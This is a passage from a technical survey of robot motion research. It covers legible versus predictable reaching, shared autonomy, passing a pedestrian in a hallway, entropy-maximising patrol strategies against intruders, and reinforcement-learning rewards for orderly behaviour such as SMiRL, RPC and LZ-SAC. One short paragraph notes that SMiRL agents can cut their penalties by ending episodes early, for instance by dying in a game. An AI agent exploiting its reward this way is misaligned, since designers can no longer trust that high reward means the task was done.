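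Other participants did not know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it. A wrong guess scored zero, and a right one scored more the earlier it came. The legible reaches averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, compared with about 2.5 for random guessing. The effect was again small (η² = .02) and was weaker for the human than for the dot and HERB.

The researchers found a larger effect when they varied β, the limit on how far the path could curve. They analysed answers from 297 people, each of whom saw a dot follow one of seven paths, from straight to extremely exaggerated. The limit explained about 20% of the variation in legibility scores. Scores rose until β reached 40 and then levelled off, although the researchers had predicted a fall.

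Most people who saw the widest curves had stopped the video near the beginning, so their scores gave no information about the middle of the movement. The researchers therefore showed the first half of a path to 90 more people and asked them to guess the goal and rate their confidence. People were more confident of the right goal at β = 40 than at 320. They were also more willing at 320 to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal.

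### Partners who act on what they see

People working with a robot can be held up if they guess its goal late, unlike people watching a video of it. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the participant gathered the ingredients that went with that colour. Participants could start sooner if they recognised early which cup the robot was reaching for. The main test was the third order, when the two remaining cups stood close together and far from the robot.

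Every participant worked with predictable, legible and "functional" motion, in balanced order and without knowing what differed between them. Functional motion only has to reach the cup without hitting anything. A planner produced it by trying random arm positions and linking them into a path. The researchers generated several such paths and used the least legible, so the experiment tested a bad case of functional motion rather than an average one. All the reaches took the same time.

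The researchers measured how long people took to identify the cup, how long the task took, and how much people moved while the robot was moving. They also collected ratings of fluency, trust and comfort. Participants found predictable motion easier to work with than functional motion, and legible motion did better than predictable motion. Some participants thought the functional motion meant the robot was searching the space or trying to deceive them.

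Participants rated whichever motion was easier to coordinate with as closer to what they had expected. Sometimes this was the legible motion, even though the practice round had used predictable motion. In a follow-up where people did not have to infer the robot's goal, they rated the predictable motion as more predictable. A person's report that a robot "moved as expected" may therefore partly reflect how easy the robot was to work with.

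Legible motion can also help a person who is steering the robot. In shared control, the user pushes a joystick while software estimates which object the user wants and helps to move the arm towards it. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, the user cannot tell which one the software has picked. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, designed a controller that shows this through its movements. At each step it scores a possible action a by

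L(a) = log π(a | estimated goal) − log π(a | strongest rival goal),

where π is the probability that a user with that goal would take the action. This is the amount of evidence the action gives for one goal over the other. The controller picks the action that maximises λL minus the distance that would remain to the estimated goal. With λ = 0 it ignores legibility.

In a simulation, 20 people steered a disc towards one of two close targets, and the program paused halfway to question them. With λ = 0, they correctly named the software's estimate in 54% of trials, little better than chance. The figure rose to 96% at λ = 5 and 99% at λ = 10. Ratings of how intuitive the motion was also rose with λ, from 3.90 to 6.70 and then 8.35 out of 10, but ratings of collaboration rose from 4.25 to 7.00 and then levelled off at 6.95. Some participants found the strongest setting too assertive.

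In the physical study, 15 people used a robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart, with five trials under ordinary assistance and five under legible assistance. With legible assistance, average ratings rose from 5.08 to 8.25 for intuitiveness and from 5.28 to 8.17 for collaboration, and users applied 27% less joystick input. Reaches took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9) because the arm left the shortest path to make its target clear. Liu and colleagues did not test cases where the software is confident and wrong. Legible motion might expose the mistake sooner, but the controller also takes more authority when it is confident, which could make the mistake harder to correct.

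Another experiment found no such benefit for people who supervise a robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to watch a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes and to pull it onto the right course when necessary. The robot was set to succeed without help in either 25% or 75% of trials, and its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading. Ten people were assigned to each of the six combinations, and each person supervised 64 trials.

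The researchers expected legible motion to help people correct a robot earlier and judge better when to intervene, but found no evidence of either. With the more competent robot, people made their first correction after 13.6 seconds on average when motion was legible and 13.5 seconds when it was predictable. With the less competent robot, the figures were 14.8 and 14.3 seconds.

The robot's competence affected people's corrections much more than its legibility did. People failed to correct 11.3% of the mistakes that the less competent robot was about to make, compared with 2.8% for the more competent one. They also made unnecessary corrections in 9.8% of the more competent robot's good trials, compared with 2.0% for the less competent one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

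Each group had only ten people, and the timing analysis treated trials by the same person as independent, which can make differences look more certain than they are. The task may also have given legible motion little chance to help. Legible motion gives its extra information early in the movement, but in the legible and predictable conditions people stepped in, on average, with only 4% to 16% of the path left.

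### Passing a robot in a hallway

In all of these experiments, people did not know which object the robot was heading for. In a corridor the destination is obvious, but an oncoming pedestrian needs to know which side the robot will pass on. Goyal and colleagues compared ways of showing a robot's intent in a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. Forty-five people walked back and forth to put stickers on boards at each end, while a wheeled robot came towards them on every crossing. Each person encountered the robot under five different controllers, in balanced order.

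The first of five controllers had no legibility term. The second made the robot's destination legible. In a corridor this means driving straight towards it, so legible and predictable motion are the same. The third signalled a passing side chosen at random in advance. The fourth estimated which side the pedestrian was heading for and signalled the other. The fifth, Social Momentum, reinforced whichever passing arrangement was already emerging between the robot and the pedestrian.

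| Controller | Competence rating (out of 9) | Seconds before closest approach when a comfortable gap was secure |
|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 1.63 |
| Adaptive passing side | 5.66 | 1.16 |
| Fixed passing side | 5.05 | 1.22 |
| No legibility term | 5.05 | 0.28 |
| Legible destination | 4.62 | 0.08 |

Participants rated the two adaptive controllers as more competent than the other three. They also walked more smoothly, accelerating less, when the robot signalled a passing side than with the other two controllers. The controller that made the robot's destination legible received the lowest competence rating and required more mental and physical effort from participants than the adaptive controllers. Participants complained that this robot ignored where they were and took the path they were on.

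The questionnaire also asked whether people could tell quickly and accurately where the robot was going, and the answers did not differ significantly between controllers. The question may have been a poor one for a corridor, where the robot always goes to the other end. Goyal and colleagues then looked for signs of legibility in the recorded movements and calculated the times in the last column of the table. A gap counts as secure once the robot and the person would pass at least 0.8 metres apart at their current velocities, provided this stays true until they pass.

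That measure was exploratory, and it does not isolate communication, because a robot that swerves early widens the gap even if the pedestrian learns nothing from the swerve. The robots that secured the gap earliest also did more of the avoiding (23% under Social Momentum, compared with 9% for the legible-destination robot). Local custom does not explain the results, however. Pairs passed on the customary side in 81% of encounters with the legible-destination robot and only 51% with the fixed-side robot, but the fixed-side robot secured the gap much earlier.

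In a second study, another 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a spoken passage and answering questions on a phone. The robot used only Social Momentum, the adaptive controller and the controller without legibility. People's ratings of the three did not differ significantly, but their movements did. The gap was secure 2.35 seconds before closest approach under Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds under the adaptive controller and 0.81 seconds without legibility. Goyal and colleagues had predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but they found no evidence that distraction changed its effect.

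### Training robots to show their goals

Planning a legible path requires a cost function that matches what people expect, and the experiment with HERB shows how hard it is to find one. An alternative is to learn the features of legible motion from data. Liu and colleagues cite 2017 work by Busch, Grizou and others as an example, which used reinforcement learning to extract these features from interactions between people and robots.

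Legibility fits easily into reinforcement learning if the designer uses Dragan and Srinivasa's observer model. The cost of the path so far cancels out, so the probability of the true goal depends only on the robot's current position, its starting position and the possible goals. A designer can include these and the time in the state, and reward the agent at every step with that probability multiplied by f(t). Unlike local entropy, this is an ordinary reward, so standard algorithms can maximise it directly.

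Most methods aim for the single most legible path, but a robot may need to be clear in one situation and quick in another. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, built a system with an adjustable legibility setting, from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). It uses diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic examples step by step. One model generates a path at the requested setting, and a second converts the path into robot actions.

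To train the system, Shi and colleagues generated many curved paths to each target and scored every point x on them by −log P(G* | x), the Shannon surprisal of the true goal G* for an observer who sees the robot at x. They gave early points more weight, ranked the paths by total score and spread the ranks evenly from −1 to 1. They describe the middle setting, 0, as the most predictable, but the ranking measures only how well a path distinguishes the true goal from the others, so a path in the middle need not be the one people expect.

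The tests simulated reaching for one of two blocks, in two and three dimensions. At the most legible setting, the system reached the target every time and kept about as far from the wrong block as an existing method for legible motion. For one target in the three-dimensional task, their separation scores were 3.88 and 3.85, compared with 3.05 for a diffusion method that ignores legibility. Lower settings gave steadily more ambiguous paths. No people took part, so it is unknown whether observers would notice the intermediate settings.

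### Why a low-entropy robot can be hard to read

A robot with a low entropy rate is not necessarily legible, although both properties concern how well an observer can tell what comes next. For example, a robot that always reaches straight for the right-hand cup has an entropy rate of zero, but when its hand is halfway there, a newcomer watching it is still only 77% sure that it is reaching for that cup.

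A robot's entropy rate does not determine how early an observer can tell its goal, even if the observer knows the robot's statistics perfectly. Suppose the robot fetches whichever of two cups a customer orders, each equally often, and the observer cannot see the order. Each reach takes ten steps. With straight reaches on a coarse grid, the paths to the two cups might share their first five positions, so the observer learns the goal at step six. With curved reaches that separate at once, the observer learns it at step one. Both kinds of reach produce exactly one bit of uncertainty, or 0.1 bits per step, because the entropy rate does not depend on when the observer learns the goal. A penalty on the entropy rate therefore does not favour revealing the goal sooner.

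A robot can also be legible and have a high entropy rate. If it picks at random among four curves to each cup, the choice adds two bits of entropy to every reach. But if all four curves bend clearly towards that cup from the first step, an observer can tell the goal immediately without being able to predict the exact path.

The experiments with people also suggest that less varied motion is not necessarily easier to read. In the tea-making task, the researchers had fixed the functional path for each reach in advance, so the robot repeated it exactly for every participant, yet people had more trouble with it than with the other two motions. In the hallway, the robot that signalled a randomly chosen side spread its paths over both halves of the corridor, while the one with a legible destination kept to a narrow band. Pedestrians secured a comfortable gap more than a second earlier with the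 first robot, although its early swerve accounts for some of that difference.

None of these researchers measured an entropy rate or trained a robot to reduce one, and the tests of PARL used simulated tasks without human participants. A low entropy rate could still help people who see the same robot every day, if they can learn its pattern. Dragan and Srinivasa mention preliminary results in which practice helped people anticipate a robot arm that kept its squared velocities low. The benefit was severely limited, especially when the arm moved less naturally.

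## Robots made hard to predict: maximising entropy rate, 2014 to 2023

Most of the early work that used trajectory entropy to control robots dealt with tasks where the robot should be hard to predict, such as guarding a building against thieves. Researchers looked for the policy with the most entropy that would still do the job. PARL uses the same kind of measure for the opposite goal of making behaviour easier to predict, which is useful when a robot works beside people.

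### Patrolling against an observant intruder

The designer of a patrol can represent the area as a graph, with a node for each site and an edge for each path between sites. *Markov Chain-Based Stochastic Strategies for Robotic Surveillance* (Duan and Bullo, 2020) cites an early proof that a single robot minimises the longest gap between visits by following the shortest closed route at full speed. However, an intruder who has watched this fixed tour can break in as the robot leaves, knowing exactly when it will return. A fixed tour also can't always visit sites in the proportions the designer wants, such as more often where there is more crime.

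Duan and Bullo therefore treat a patrol as a Markov chain. A robot at site i picks its next site j with probability p(j | i), and these probabilities determine each site's long-run share of visits. George, Jafarpour and Bullo (2018) looked for the chain with the highest entropy rate among those with a required set of visit shares. Their method needs only the map and the shares. Once the shares are fixed, the entropy rate is concave in the transition probabilities, so any local maximum is global and standard convex optimisation finds it.

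Suppose a robot patrols three sites, A, B and C, moving to a different site at each step. If it repeats the cycle A, B, C, its next site is always certain and the entropy rate is 0. If it instead tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between the other two sites, the entropy rate is 1 bit per step. Both patrols visit each site a third of the time and return to it after three steps on average.

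An intruder hides at A, knows the robot's statistics and chooses when to start an attack. The robot catches the intruder if it returns to A before the attack ends. The table also includes a robot that goes clockwise 75% of the time.

| Patrol | Entropy rate (bits per step) | Entropy of the return time (bits) | Chance of catching a 2-step attack | Chance of catching a 3-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
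| Fixed cycle | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Clockwise 75% of the time | 0.81 | 1.85 | 37.5% | 81% |
| Fair coin | 1 | 2 | 50% | 75% |

The intruder does best to attack as soon as the robot leaves, except in the 3-step attack on the fixed cycle, where timing makes no difference. The coin-flip patrol is the best of the three against a quick intruder but the worst against a slow one, whom the fixed cycle always catches. Unpredictability helps only when the intruder would have time to complete the attack between two visits of a predictable patrol.

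### The entropy of return times

An intruder who hides at one site sees only when the robot comes and goes, not the rest of its trajectory. For this case, Duan, George and Bullo (2018), in *Markov Chains with Maximum Return Time Entropy for Robotic Surveillance*, proposed measuring the entropy of the time until the robot next returns to each site, averaged over sites and weighted by each site's share of visits. Under the coin patrol, the robot returns to A after two steps with probability 1/2, after three with probability 1/4, after four with probability 1/8 and so on, which gives 2 bits.

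This measure is related to the entropy rate, but the two can differ widely. Let h be the entropy rate and πᵢ the share of visits to site i. The entropy of the full path from site i back to itself is h/πᵢ, which for the coin patrol is 3 bits. An observer at the site cannot distinguish paths of the same length, and merging outcomes can only reduce entropy, so the entropy of the return time is at most h/πᵢ. In the coin patrol, the missing bit is the direction in which the robot first set off. Multiplying by πᵢ and adding up over n sites gives an upper limit of nh. Duan and colleagues also prove a lower limit, so that

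h ≤ return-time entropy ≤ nh.

Both measures are zero on a fixed cycle. Those limits are far apart when n is large, and the patrol that maximises one measure usually doesn't maximise the other. Duan and colleagues compared three patrols on a ring of eight sites, where alternate sites needed twice as many visits as the rest. One maximised return-time entropy, one maximised the entropy rate, and one minimised the average number of steps needed to reach a site drawn at random according to the visit shares.

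| Patrol on the ring | Return-time entropy (nats) | Entropy rate (nats per step) | Average steps to reach a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum return-time entropy | 2.49 | 0.87 | 10.0 |
| Maximum entropy rate | 2.35 | 0.99 | 19.5 |
| Fastest | 1.96 | 0.46 | 6.2 |

The patrol with the highest entropy rate took almost twice as long to reach a site as the one with the highest return-time entropy. Duan and colleagues found that the return-time patrol has a net flow around the graph, so it makes progress while its timing stays uncertain.

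Their method needs the map, the visit shares and the travel times, which can differ by path and direction. Return-time entropy usually has no closed formula, so they ignore very long returns and improve the transition probabilities by gradient steps. Starting the optimisation from different points led to slightly different solutions, which suggests that the problem is not convex and that the method may miss the best patrol.

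The method was tested on a map of 12 places in San Francisco, using travel times by car and visiting each place in proportion to its recorded crimes. The resulting patrol had a return-time entropy of 5.01 nats, compared with 2.47 for the fastest patrol, but it took an average of 64 minutes to reach a site instead of 24.

Duan and colleagues then simulated an intruder who learns the return times at one site and waits for the best moment to attack. On a four-by-four grid, the patrol with maximum return-time entropy caught this intruder more often than the other two when attacks were short or of moderate length. The patrol with the maximum entropy rate came in between. On the San Francisco map, the return-time patrol beat the fastest one only when attacks were fairly short. The researchers call their patrol a heuristic because they did not optimise it against this intruder.

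### Tasks that come to an end

A patrol goes on indefinitely, but many tasks end. If a robot takes a random path to a loading bay and then stays there, its entropy rate is zero, however unpredictable the path was. For such tasks, researchers maximise the total entropy of the trajectory instead.

*Maximizing Entropy over Markov Processes* (Biondi, Legay and colleagues, 2014) took this approach for a purpose unrelated to robots. If a Markov process models a piece of software, its maximum entropy measures how much information an adversary could get out of it. Savas, Ornik and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, describe the earlier results and build on them. Biondi and colleagues studied Markov chains in which each transition probability is known only to lie within a given range. They showed that total entropy is

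H = Σ l(x) ξ(x), summed over the states x,

where l(x) is the local entropy and ξ(x) is the expected number of visits to x. The total is finite only if every state that the process keeps returning to has a single possible successor. They computed the maximum in special cases but gave no general algorithm.

Savas and colleagues use an example to show that tossing a fair coin at every choice need not maximise entropy. The agent starts with two actions. One leads to a second choice between two continuations and the other leads straight on, so there are three possible paths. With fair coins, their probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. The best policy takes the branching action with probability 2/3, which makes all three paths equally likely and raises the entropy to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

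A robot can also add to its total entropy by wasting time. Suppose that at each step it leaves with probability δ and otherwise waits. The uncertainty about when it will leave is 2 bits for δ = 1/2 and 8.1 bits for δ = 1/100, and it grows without limit as δ approaches 0. In that case no policy maximises total entropy, so Savas and colleagues cap the expected time to finish.

Their method needs the transition probabilities for every state and action, and a task written in temporal logic, a formal language for instructions such as "never enter a red area, and eventually reach the green one and stay there". They maximise total entropy while requiring the robot to complete the task with at least a chosen probability. They prove that this problem is convex, so a solver can find the global maximum efficiently.

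To test how hard the paths were to predict, they simulated an observer who knows all the transition probabilities. At each step the observer asks yes-or-no questions ("did it go there?"), starting with the likeliest next state. In a randomly generated problem with 200 states, the highest achievable probability of reaching the target without entering an unsafe state was 75%. When the designer required a probability of only 50%, the observer needed about twice as many questions as it did with an earlier algorithm for randomising policies. The new method also did at least as well as a second algorithm, which maximised only the randomness of the actions and did not use the environment's randomness.

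For tasks that never end, such as repeatedly visiting two stations, total entropy is usually infinite. *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) therefore returns to the entropy rate and defines the maximum rate of a Markov decision process as the highest value any policy can reach or approach.

### Robots that cannot see their full state

A robot with poor sensors may not know exactly where it is, although someone watching it does. Savas, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, studied how unpredictable such a robot can be while still earning a required amount of reward. They maximise the total entropy of its true states over a fixed number of steps, or a discounted sum of the entropy added at each step. The designer must know the transition probabilities and the probability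 of each sensor reading in each state.

They prove that a robot with perfect sensors can always be at least as unpredictable as one with imperfect sensors. With imperfect sensors, finding the best policy is generally intractable because it may depend on everything the robot has observed. They therefore give the robot a small, fixed number of memory states and search for good action probabilities by solving a series of convex approximations. In practice, the search usually finds a policy that meets the reward requirement, but it can fail, and any such policy it finds is only a local optimum.

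In one test, a robot had to cross a building with four rooms, on a grid of 100 cells, in 12 steps, the minimum possible. It could observe only which room it was in and its position relative to the doors. The policy from the new method sent the robot through room 1 half the time and room 3 the other half. A policy designed only to meet the reward requirement always sent it through room 1, so an observer could easily predict its route. The less predictable policy was just as fast in this building.

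### Why the maximum needs a coin and the minimum does not

Savas and colleagues point out that the best policy for maximising entropy is typically randomised, whereas a deterministic policy is enough in classical reward problems. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy is also enough to minimise the entropy rate.

The three-site patrol shows why. If the robot goes clockwise with probability q, its entropy rate is

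h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

This curve peaks at q = 1/2, where the robot mixes the two directions equally, and falls to zero at q = 0 and q = 1, where it always picks the same direction. More generally, an observer who doesn't see the coin toss that picks the robot's action is, on average, at least as uncertain about the next state as one who does. The entropy from mixing actions in a state is therefore at least the average of their separate entropies, so no mixture has lower entropy than the least uncertain single action.

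The parcel robot's environment is also random, but the pattern is the same. Its entropy rate is lowest when it always takes the dry route A. The rate is highest, at 0.481 bits per step, when the robot chooses its route at random and takes route B, with the slippery ramp, about 74% of the time. It favours B because that route is shorter and the slip adds randomness of its own.

The entropy rate also suits guard robots better than robots meant to be predictable, because it is a lower limit on an observer's average surprise. That limit holds even for an intruder who has learned all of a guard robot's statistics. A robot meant to be predictable would need an upper limit, which a low entropy rate does not give for observers who have not yet learned its statistics.

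### What the designer has to know

All of these methods work from a model that the designer supplies. In the patrol papers, the robot always reaches the site it sets out for, so the designer chooses the transition probabilities directly. In the other papers, actions can have random outcomes, and the designer must supply the probabilities of those outcomes or, for Biondi and colleagues, at least their ranges.

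An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually starts without these probabilities. It can still learn which actions earn reward, because it receives a reward after each one, but it gets no such signal for entropy. If the parcel robot slips left once, it can't tell from that slip whether it slips left half the time or nearly always, and these two cases have very different entropies. The robot has to cross the ramp many times to estimate the probabilities, and with continuous positions it may never visit exactly the same state twice. Jarne Ornia and colleagues identify the earlier work's need for a complete model as its main difference from PARL, which learns a model from sampled transitions and uses it to estimate entropy.

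## Early rewards for simple and repeatable behaviour, 2019 to 2023

Before PARL, three research groups found ways to reward orderly behaviour in agents that start without knowing their environment's transition probabilities. Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning (SMiRL) rewards an agent for being in familiar states. Robust Predictable Control (RPC) penalizes it for the information it takes from its observations. Lempel-Ziv Soft Actor-Critic (LZ-SAC) penalizes it for sequences of actions that a data-compression program cannot shorten. The researchers mainly wanted agents that keep their surroundings stable, cope with disturbances or learn faster, and none of them tested whether people could predict the agents.

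### Paying for familiar states

Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, start from the idea that living things survive by holding off the disorder around them, and suggest that a search for order could produce useful behaviour in artificial agents too. Their agent fits a density, meaning a probability distribution over states, to the states it has already visited in the current episode. Its reward for entering state x is

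r(x) = log p(x),

where p is the latest fitted density. This is Shannon's surprise with a minus sign, so familiar states earn more. The agent needs no other reward.

Suppose a robot can be in any of four rooms and estimates its density by counting visits, starting with one imaginary visit to each room. After five real visits to the hall and one to the office, the hall has a probability of 6/10, the office 2/10 and the other two rooms 1/10 each. If the reward is the base-2 logarithm of the room's probability, the robot receives a reward of −0.74 for entering the hall again, −2.32 for the office and −3.32 for a room it has not yet seen. Each visit to the hall raises the hall's probability, which increases the reward for the next visit.

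Training alternates between two steps. The agent adds each new state to its record and refits the density, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses the resulting rewards to improve the policy. The reward for a state depends on the earlier part of the episode, so the policy also receives the density's parameters as input. Without them, the same state would earn different rewards with nothing in the policy's input to account for the difference.

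To see what this reward minimises, let q(x) be the share of time that the agent really spends in state x. Its average surprise is

−Σ q(x) log p(x) = H(q) + D(q, p), summed over the states x,

where H(q) is the entropy of the visited states and D(q, p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to p. The divergence is never negative, so the average surprise is an upper limit on the entropy of the visited states, and the agent lowers that limit as it learns.

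In an undisturbed room, an agent could collect this reward by standing still. Berseth and colleagues studied environments that change on their own, where the agent has to act to keep things familiar. In Tetris, for example, pieces keep falling, and an agent that ignores them soon faces boards it has never seen. If it clears rows, the board stays nearly empty, so the agent keeps seeing similar boards.

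Without any task reward, SMiRL agents learned to play Tetris and the shooting game Doom, to keep a simulated humanoid from falling, and to escape enemies in a maze. Berseth and colleagues also found that agents learned ordinary tasks faster when they received the SMiRL reward alongside the task reward.

With discrete states, the reward log p(x) is never above zero, so an agent can reduce its total losses by ending the episode early, for instance by dying in the game. A designer can prevent this by restarting the game without ending the episode, so that the losses continue.

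*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applies the SMiRL reward to simulated energy pricing, adding it with a weight of about 0.12 to a reward based on energy use. An agent trained on both rewards produced steadier energy use than one trained on the energy reward alone. Steadiness was measured by sample entropy, which is low when similar stretches of a time series tend to continue in similar ways. Unlike SMiRL's own reward, this measure takes the order of events into account.

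### Two states visited in turn

SMiRL's density records how often the agent visits each state but not in what order. A robot that alternates forever between states A and B spends half its time in each, so the entropy of the visited states is 1 bit, the highest possible for two states. But the robot's current state always determines its next one, so the entropy rate is 0.

| Movement between A and B | Entropy of visited states (bits) | Entropy rate (bits per step) |
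|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation | 1 | 0 |
| Fair coin at every step | 1 | 1 |
| A with probability 90% at every step, B otherwise | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Once its density estimate has settled, SMiRL gives the same average reward to the robot that strictly alternates between two states and the robot that chooses by coin toss, although the alternating robot is perfectly predictable and the coin-tossing one is as unpredictable as two states allow. It gives the highest reward to the robot that picks A 90% of the time, which an observer would find harder to predict than the alternating one.

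Jarne Ornia and colleagues use the same pair of states, except that their robot has a tiny chance of staying at A. This makes the chain aperiodic, as their theory requires. If that chance is 1%, the entropy of the visited states is still almost exactly 1 bit, but the entropy rate is only 0.04 bits per step.

In the long run, the entropy rate is never higher than the entropy of the visited states, because knowing the present state cannot increase the average uncertainty about the next one. An agent that spends nearly all its time in one state is therefore predictable by both measures. SMiRL fails when the task requires the agent to visit many states, because it penalises a regular tour as heavily as random wandering over the same states.

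### Charging for what the agent has to look at

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) argue in *Robust Predictable Control* that agents rely on far more information than they need. A lane-keeping system may receive millions of bits from its camera but needs only a few bits about where the car is in its lane. Their method, RPC, trains an agent to maximise reward while using no more than a set number of bits.

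The agent has three parts. An encoder φ(z | x) turns the state x into a short description z, called the representation. The policy chooses an action u based on z alone. A latent model m(z′ | z, u) predicts the next representation z′ from the current representation and action, before the agent observes the next state x′.

The number of bits that the agent takes from a state is the mutual information between x and z, which measures how much knowing the state reduces the uncertainty about the representation. It equals the average of

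log φ(z | x) − log φ̄(z),

where φ̄(z) is how often z occurs overall. That frequency is hard to compute, so one can replace it with a guess m(z). The average then becomes the mutual information plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from φ̄ to m. A wrong guess therefore overstates the number of bits, and a better guess overstates it less.

Earlier methods used the same guess at every step, usually a standard normal distribution. RPC uses the latent model's prediction, so the information cost of the next observation is

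c = log φ(z′ | x′) − log m(z′ | z, u).

The agent's reward at each step becomes r − λc, where λ is the penalty per bit. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as subtracting reward for the bits in the agent's representation and restoring it for those the agent predicted.

The average penalty is the divergence between the encoder's distribution after an observation and the latent model's prediction before it. If both are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the penalty is 2 nats (2.9 bits) when their centres are 2 apart and 0.18 bits when they are 0.5 apart. If the representation stays at 3, a fixed prediction centred on zero gives a penalty of 6.5 bits at every step, although nothing new is happening, while a latent model that has learned to predict 3 gives no penalty.

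The agent can reduce the penalty on its observations by leaving irrelevant details out of the representation, improving the latent model, or changing which situations it enters. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the critic's estimates include penalties on future observations, and the policy learns to avoid situations that require close observation. When the penalty is near zero, the predicted representation is almost as good as the observed one, so the agent can act with almost no new observations.

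Eysenbach and colleagues built RPC on an existing version of SAC. Each training update uses a batch of stored transitions. The algorithm calculates an information penalty for each transition, subtracts it from the reward and updates the critic. It then updates the encoder, latent model and policy together on a single objective. Finally, it raises λ if the agent is over its bit budget and lowers λ if the agent is under it. The critic can use the full state because the bit budget applies only to the policy.

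### How much RPC gained from compression

The claim that RPC achieves up to five times higher reward compares it with a standard information bottleneck, which compresses each observation separately, when both use the same number of bits. For a simulated two-legged walker at 0.3 bits per observation, Eysenbach and colleagues report these returns:

| Method at 0.3 bits per observation | Return | RPC's return as a multiple |
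|---|---|---|
| RPC | 3,562 | 1 |
| Bottleneck with a recurrent network | 1,978 | 1.8 |
| Other bottleneck methods | about 530 | 6.7 |

The multiple in the last row is above the headline figure of five, but RPC has a much smaller advantage over the method with a recurrent network, which can also use earlier observations. Both comparisons are with agents that also have a limit on how many bits they can use. Across all six tasks, two of which used camera images, RPC beat the other compression methods at the same bitrate in almost every case. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that policies that use few bits often earn less reward on the tasks they were trained on, and doubt that this limitation can be removed.

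The limit on bits also changed how the agents behaved. In a driving simulation, agents with smaller bit budgets overtook fewer cars, because overtaking through the oncoming lane requires precise information about where the other cars are. In a second version, where the car had to stay in its lane, the agent used more bits per observation when another car was within 15 metres. A compressed policy avoided this by keeping more than 30 metres away. A simulated walker needed the most bits whenever a foot touched the ground, so its compressed policy took longer steps.

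### Robustness and transfer

An agent that relies little on its observations should cope better when its sensors fail. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this by deleting observations at random, which they had not done in training. RPC filled each gap with its latent model's prediction. All the methods performed about equally well when no observations were missing, but RPC earned more reward than the others when a larger share was missing. Two of the other methods also filled gaps with a learned model, but they added it to a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. RPC's advantage therefore seems to come from training the policy and model together.

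A theorem in the paper limits how much an agent can lose by acting without any observations after the first. If the total information cost of an episode, discounted like the reward, is C nats, the loss is at most

R √(C/2),

where R is the highest return that any trajectory can earn. This says nothing useful once C reaches 2, because the limit is then as large as R. With γ = 0.99, C stays below 2 only if the agent uses less than about 0.02 nats per step. The tests with missing observations allowed 0.1 bits on one body and 3 bits on the other, so the theorem does not explain those results.

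In further tests, an adversary altered either the state of a four-legged "ant" or its observations to make it perform badly. Agents that used fewer bits kept more of their reward. When the adversary changed the state, agents that used 3 bits or more flipped over, while those that used fewer stayed upright. The compressed agents also coped better when the researchers made the body heavier or reduced its friction with the ground. The researchers made these last changes much larger than those in earlier research because ordinary agents already coped with smaller ones. Eysenbach and colleagues do not claim that compression is the best way to make an agent robust.

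They also tested whether the representations were useful for other tasks. They trained a simulated arm to push an object to various goals, using a representation of only three numbers. For each new task, an optimiser chose one or two starting representations. From each one, the policy acted for 75 or 100 steps without observations, while the latent model supplied every later representation. This method learned to press a button, open a drawer and push an object past a wall faster than an SAC agent that started from scratch, although SAC eventually did better on the task with the wall.

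RPC makes the agent's next representation predictable to the agent's own latent model, but a bystander sees neither the representation nor the model. The information cost also excludes randomness that does not come from observations. Suppose the encoder chooses z′ from two options by a fair coin toss in every state, and the latent model predicts each option with probability 1/2. The information cost is then zero, although the toss may determine which way the robot turns. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the maximum-entropy objective behind SAC is a special case of their objective, in which the representation is the action itself and the latent model's prediction is uniform. RPC therefore rewards some kinds of randomness as an entropy bonus does.

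### Rewarding actions that compress well

Walking repeats the same leg movements, so a recording of a good walker's actions should compress well. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) rewarded agents for compressible action sequences. They developed two agents that extend SAC, one with a learned model of action sequences and the other with an ordinary compression program.

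The agent with the learned model is the Soft Predictable Actor-Critic (SPAC). A transformer, a type of neural network used in language models, predicts the next action from recent ones. If it gives action u probability q(u | past actions), the agent's reward is

r − α [ log π(u | x) − log q(u | past actions) ].

SPAC therefore earns more reward for actions that the transformer predicts. It can raise this reward by going to states where its actions will be regular, or by choosing actions now that help the transformer predict later ones. The second strategy is similar to legible motion, except that the observer is a program whose only input is actions.

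LZ-SAC replaces the transformer with LZ4, a fast compression program that looks for repeated passages. When a passage has occurred before, LZ4 stores a pointer that records how far back it was and how long it is. For a robot that alternates between left and right for 20 actions, LZ4 can store the first pair and an instruction to copy the remaining 18 actions from two places back. A sequence of 20 coin tosses has few long repeats and usually takes more space. The agent's reward is

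r − α [ log π(u | x) + Δ ],

where Δ is the extra length that the new action adds to the compressed sequence. Motor commands are continuous and almost never repeat exactly, so the agent first multiplies them by 100 and rounds down. This leaves about 200 levels for commands between −1 and 1.

A fixed compression program applies the same rules throughout training and takes little computing time. The transformer has to learn the agent's behaviour while that behaviour is changing, so SPAC's reward keeps shifting.

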